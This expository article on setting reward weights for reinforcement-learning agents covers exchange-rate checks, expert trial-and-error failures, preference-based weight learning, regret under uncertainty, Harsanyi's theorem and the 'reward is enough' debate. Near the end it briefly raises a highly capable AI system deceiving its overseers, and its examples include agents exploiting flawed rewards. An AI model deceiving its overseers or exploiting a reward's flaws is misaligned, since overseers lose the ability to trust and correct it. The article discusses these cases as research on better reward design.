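Most designers choose weights by trial and error, changing the numbers until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. But a weight can produce good-looking behaviour and still imply a judgement that nobody would defend. One way to check is to read the weight as an exchange rate between task completion and safety.

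### Weights as exchange rates

With a penalty weight of 1.2, the storeroom robot will take up to 1.2 extra steps to avoid each unit of harm, or up to 12 extra steps to avoid 10 units. An owner who knows what a unit of harm costs to repair can judge, without training anything, whether this weight is reasonable.

The same check works for risk. Suppose the robot earns 20 for arriving and scores 0 if it stays in its dock. At λ = 1.2, a trip by the middle route scores 20 − 10 − 4.8 = 5.2. Suppose the robot sometimes topples a shelf after 5 steps, which does 50 units of harm and ends the trip, for a score of −5 − 60 = −65. Since 65/5.2 = 12.5, sending the robot out scores better on average than leaving it in its dock if it completes more than 12.5 trips for every shelf it topples. If the owner finds that rate absurd, the weight or the arrival bonus is wrong.

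In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked, a car that completes its trip and a car that crashes halfway. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. Even the strictest would, on average, score driving above staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

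Some designers keep collision penalties low so that an agent early in training doesn't learn to avoid driving altogether. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start low, as it did in the SafeLife experiments, provided that it ends at its true value. They examined eight papers whose rewards included hints to help the agent learn, and none explicitly separated the hints from the real objective.

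Overlapping penalties can also obscure the actual trade-off between task reward and safety. If a reward function penalizes collisions and then penalizes repairs separately, damage to the car counts twice.

### What goes wrong with trial and error

Booth and colleagues tested the practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Each reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry and thirsty. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. The correlation between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was only 0.07.

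They then gave 30 experts an hour to design a reward for the same task. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the experts added something to it. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed the task in at least one layout of the grid.

The main cause was that experts graded each situation by how good it looked and forgot that rewards add up. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step.

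Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient test of overfitting because the discarded reward may have done worse with the other two algorithms.

Language models make similar mistakes when they write rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a generated reward that gave 0.02 for every step forward in a task with a locked door. Fifty steps therefore added up to a full point, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

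*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated systems in which a language model repeatedly writes a reward, trains a policy and revises the reward. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

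Watching the robot might not have revealed the problem, and a designer who tunes a reward until the behaviour looks right can correct only visible faults. When two of the researchers rated videos for whether the agent had completed its task, their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark's scores for simple manipulation (0.78) but only weakly for care tasks (0.36), where success depends on forces that a video doesn't show.

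### Choosing from a displayed front

A designer can avoid choosing a weight in advance by training several policies and showing the owner how each one performs. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) builds a general framework around this idea. The reward records what happened, and a separate utility function expresses how much the user values it. The agent learns a policy for each of many possible utility functions, and the end user chooses one.

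Their example is a mining company that could take a risky course and breach its delivery contracts. The breach carries a known penalty p and does unknown damage h to the company's reputation:

utility = value of the ore − (p + h) if the company breaches a contract

Suppose the safe plan always yields ore worth 100, while the risky plan yields 60 or 160 with equal odds and breaches a contract in the bad case. If p is 10, the risky plan is worth 110 − (10 + h)/2, or 105 − h/2, so it is better only if h is below 10. The managers only need to judge whether the damage to their reputation would exceed 10.

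If the owner's utility is a weighted sum, picking the middle route in the storeroom implies a weight between 1 and 1.5. The designer can check this range against the owner's choice in another storeroom. If that choice implies a weight above 3, one of the two choices was a mistake or the owner cares about something the figures leave out.

Comparing the options is easy with three routes and two objectives. With nine objectives, few people could do it reliably, so the designer has to learn their preferences in smaller pieces.

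### Learning weights from comparisons

Users can compare two runs more easily than they can choose a numerical weight. Suppose the owner prefers the middle route to both the fast one and the careful one. If the owner's utility is a weighted sum, the first preference implies that λ is above 1, and the second implies that it is below 1.5.

People sometimes answer inconsistently, so most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better option usually wins, and wins more often when the difference is large:

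P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(total of A − total of B))

The total is T + λH, and lower is better. The algorithm picks the λ that makes the user's answers most probable. For these two answers, that λ is about 1.25.

The model can mislead if the user's utility isn't a weighted sum. Suppose the middle route does 6 units of harm and the owner still prefers it to both others. No weight fits both answers, so the model attributes the conflict to noise and estimates λ at about 1.05. At that weight, the fast route has the lowest total, so the owner gets the most harmful route despite choosing the middle one twice. Giving the same answers again wouldn't change the estimate.

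In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) tested several ways to learn weights. They trained one network to search simulated houses for an object, with weights on five objectives as an input. They then estimated users' weights and measured their similarity to weights that experts had chosen, where 1 means the proportions are identical.

| What the user provides | Similarity to the experts' weights |
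|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.358 |
| 500 comparisons of single runs | 0.897 |
| 25 comparisons of groups, two runs in each group | 0.935 |
| A written instruction, which ChatGPT turns into weights | 0.614 |

Giving all five objectives the same weight would score at least 0.447 whatever weights the experts had chosen, so the 50 ordinary comparisons did worse than using no information. The 25 group comparisons did far better, although users had to watch 100 runs in both cases. All the runs in a group come from the same weights, which makes the difference between two groups easier to see.

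Accurate weights didn't guarantee that people recognised the intended behaviour. Hwang and colleagues showed people two runs, one of them meant for a given scenario, and asked which suited the scenario better. People picked the intended run 65% of the time with the group method and 60% with a written instruction, where guessing would give 50%. For many users, a single instruction may be the better trade-off. The group method also assumes that preferences are linear and never change.

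*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses comparisons to learn the objectives themselves. Each question gives a set of weights and asks which of two short stretches of behaviour is better under them. The algorithm learns a reward for each objective from the answers, which is useful when nobody can write a formula for something like passenger comfort. The trained agents did about as well as agents given the true rewards on standard benchmarks, and better in energy storage and highway driving.

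A program with access to the true rewards answered all the questions. A person would have to say which of two rides is better "if safety counts for 0.7 and comfort for 0.3", and would need to understand what those numbers mean. With this method, someone still has to choose the weights for the final policy.

Comparisons can also help people who set weights by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for a simulated moon lander. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preferences between the clips in each pair, and the return their own weights gave each clip. Six also received a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert.

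Agents trained on the final weights of these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With such small groups, both figures are uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points. Participants who saw the score also reported 30% lower mental workload, but they adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

### Standards from outside

Sometimes a figure for the trade-off already exists. Government agencies in the United States use a "value of statistical life" to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. Knox and colleagues give the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 as $11.6 million, which values a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. They suggest expressing every effect of driving in money, so the designer can add them up without further weights.

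Suppose a faster route saves ten minutes for a passenger who values time at $24 an hour. The saving is worth $4, so the route is acceptable if it adds a risk of death below about one in three million. The calculation doesn't include who bears that risk, which may be a pedestrian rather than the passenger who saves the time.

Standards can also supply a harm limit. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites an international standard to judge the care robot's force, and a limit from that standard would have ruled out the policy regardless of the weights. For cars, the accident rate of human drivers is an obvious starting point.

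The choice of measure still matters. California requires companies to report how far their cars drive between "disengagements", moments when the self-driving system switches off or a safety driver takes over. A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble makes this figure look worse but makes the distance between collisions look better.

A designer who has no numerical standard for a weight can choose one that keeps certain outcomes in the right order. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that search for information. The reward is an answer score between 0 and 1, plus 0.25 times a score, also between 0 and 1, for progress in finding the right material. A fully correct answer therefore always earns more than a completely wrong one. But progress can still lift a worse answer above a better one. An answer that scores 0.6 with full progress earns 0.85, while an answer that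 scores 0.8 with no progress earns 0.8.

The same reasoning narrows the range of λ for the robot. If the owner requires the careful route to outrank the fast one, λ has to be above 1.2.

### Choosing a policy when the weight is uncertain

The owner may still know only that λ lies between 0.5 and 2. One option is to choose the route with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between a route's total and the lowest total available at the same λ. The table shows each route's total at both ends of the range.

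| Route | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 24 | 8 |
| Middle | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Careful | 16 | 16 | 7 |

The middle route has the smallest worst-case regret. If the owner instead wants the lowest worst-case total, the careful route is best, since its total never exceeds 16. If every λ in the range is equally likely and the owner wants the lowest average total, the middle route is best again, because the average total depends only on the average weight, 1.25.

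If the middle route causes 6 units of harm, its largest regret is 6, still lower than that of either other route. A robot that keeps to one route would therefore take the middle route, although no single weight would select it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes a way to estimate the range. It treats the designer's reward as incomplete evidence of what they want. In its example, a designer who never thought about lava writes a reward for crossing terrain. The reward gives lava an arbitrary value, and the robot drives into it. The method instead infers a probability for each possible true reward, so the robot can recognise that the designer's reward provides little evidence about lava and avoid it.

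Well-chosen tests can also narrow the range. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an algorithm picked driving situations to give a simulated designer the most information about the weights. This recovered better weights than picking situations at random or for their difficulty. In one useful test, the car crashed on an almost empty road with two other vehicles.

Some errors in a weight do no damage. Setting λ to 1.4 instead of 1.1 leaves the robot on the original middle route, but setting it to 1.01 instead of 0.99 changes the route. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found a similar difference in simulated traffic. Penalising acceleration too little did not worsen performance on the true objective, but penalising lane changes too little did, with a sudden drop as the models became more capable.

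### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

All these methods look for the right weights, which assumes that there are some. The best-known argument for that assumption is Harsanyi's theorem of 1955, which Pitis used in his proof about discount factors. Harsanyi wrote about combining the preferences of the members of a society, but his reasoning also applies to objectives. The theorem has three assumptions:

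- The ranking of options on each objective follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choice under risk.
- The overall ranking follows the same axioms.
- If two options are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall.

The overall utility must then be

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + constant

where uᵢ is the utility on objective i. By the third assumption, U can depend only on the expected utilities of the separate objectives. By the second, the utility of a coin toss between two options is the average of their utilities. A function that always averages in this way is linear. The weights are positive if an improvement on one objective, with no loss on the others, always makes an option better.

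The theorem concerns a sum of utilities, not of raw measurements, so it does not by itself justify the penalty λH. For example, u₂ could be −H², which makes each further unit of harm worse than the last. The penalty λH follows only if the owner is indifferent between 5 units of harm for certain and equal odds of 0 and 10.

Knox and colleagues give a similar example for progress. If utility is the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. They would much prefer the second taxi, and a nonlinear utility for progress can express this preference within Harsanyi's sum. The theorem does not determine the weights in that sum.

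People who reject fixed weights can reject any of the assumptions. Röpke's patient, for example, multiplies effectiveness by comfort. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), and treatment C gives (1, 1) or (0, 0), each with equal odds. The two treatments offer the same chances on each objective, so Harsanyi's third assumption implies that they are equally good. But for this patient A always has a utility of 0, while C averages 0.5. The patient cares about getting both benefits together, which seems reasonable.

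A limit on average harm conflicts with the second assumption. An owner who sets the limit at 5 units prefers a fair coin toss between the fast and careful routes to either route alone, because the toss just meets the limit and takes 6 fewer steps on average than the careful route. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a coin toss can't be better than both of its outcomes.

### Harms that should not have a price

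A strict priority order breaks another of these axioms, continuity. Under continuity, if a successful trip is better than staying parked, and staying parked is better than a crash, then some small enough chance of a crash makes driving and staying parked equally good. Knox and colleagues rely on this when they calculate acceptable crash rates. Someone who thinks no amount of time saved can justify a death may deny that such a chance exists.

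Almost every trip carries some risk of death, so a car that gave safety strict priority would never drive anywhere. People who drive to work accept a small risk for an ordinary benefit, and a value of statistical life only makes explicit the rate at which they trade one for the other.

The view is more persuasive when it concerns what an agent does on purpose. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe software that trades a household's home-generated electricity, mainly to keep the home comfortable and cut costs. False bids might help it do so, but they consider such manipulation unacceptable even if it earns the most reward. Under a finite penalty, cheating would still be worthwhile if the profit were large enough, and the loss-averse curves of Smith and colleagues would raise that threshold without removing it. A flat prohibition would still leave the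 software able to act, since it can always place an honest bid.

Prohibitions therefore suit acts that the agent can always avoid. Risks that it can only reduce need either a finite penalty or a limit above zero. The storeroom robot can follow a rule never to enter an aisle where someone is working, but it can't guarantee that nobody will ever step in front of it.

### Is a single reward enough?

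The same disagreement appears in a larger debate about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich environment. For instance, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs to perceive, remember and plan. They say one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

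Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum can't reach compromises in concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict priority order. They also argue that multi-objective learning is the more general approach, not a special case as Silver and colleagues hold, because a single reward is a list of length one and a method for lists of rewards covers both.

Part of this dispute arises because the two sides are addressing different questions. Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim that many possible rewards would produce intelligent abilities from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, that a reward can express any goal. A squirrel could become clever by pursuing a goal that leaves out most of what we care about. The concave region of the Pareto front is evidence against the older hypothesis, or against weighted sums in particular.

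Two theoretical papers from 2023 examine which goals a single reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Michael Bowling and colleagues) shows that a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step, can represent a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more condition on how preferences carry over from one step to the next. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate) shows that such a reward can reproduce a ranking based on several expected returns only if the ranking is equivalent to ordering by a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out strict priorities and thresholds on average harm.

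These results concern the ranking of all policies, but a designer may need only the best one, so a single reward can do more than the results might suggest. Silver and colleagues note that a designer can write a reward to induce any particular behaviour. For example, rewarding the robot for each square along the changed middle route would make that route optimal. But the designer would have to know the desired route already, which defeats much of the purpose of learning.

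A designer can also turn a limit of 5 units of harm on every trip into an ordinary reward by recording the harm so far in the state and giving the robot a very large penalty for passing 5. This doesn't work for a limit on the average harm over many trips, because no single trip breaks that limit.

### Oversight, revision and who decides

The other objections in the reply would apply even if a single reward could express every goal. The first is that an agent that has learned separate values can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, even if the owner's utility is exactly a weighted sum. Knox and colleagues give the example of fuel prices, which change often and affect how much weight a car should give to fuel use.

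Separate estimates for each objective also help explain the agent's choices. As with the household robot that hit a vase, people can see what the agent gave up and what it gained in return. Vamplew and colleagues propose that people review these trade-offs repeatedly, each time changing the policy, retraining the agent or adding an overlooked objective as needed. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose agent has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the agent can detect that it has no information about which trade-off people prefer, it can ask someone or shut down safely.

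They concede that a far more intelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways people can't follow. A list of objectives wouldn't prevent that, though they expect a list to be more transparent than a single number. A single reward doesn't exclude supervision either, since Silver and colleagues allow people to provide the reward through feedback.

In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues also object to engineers setting the trade-off. The engineers of a self-driving car, for example, are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for how others use it. Vamplew and colleagues want the decision to rest with people who are responsible and can see the available trade-offs before they choose.

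Someone must still decide who gets to choose from the Pareto front. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents among those with an interest in how a car drives, and they found no established way to measure how well a reward serves them all. If only the car's owner chooses, the choice may favour speed, because other people bear part of the harm.
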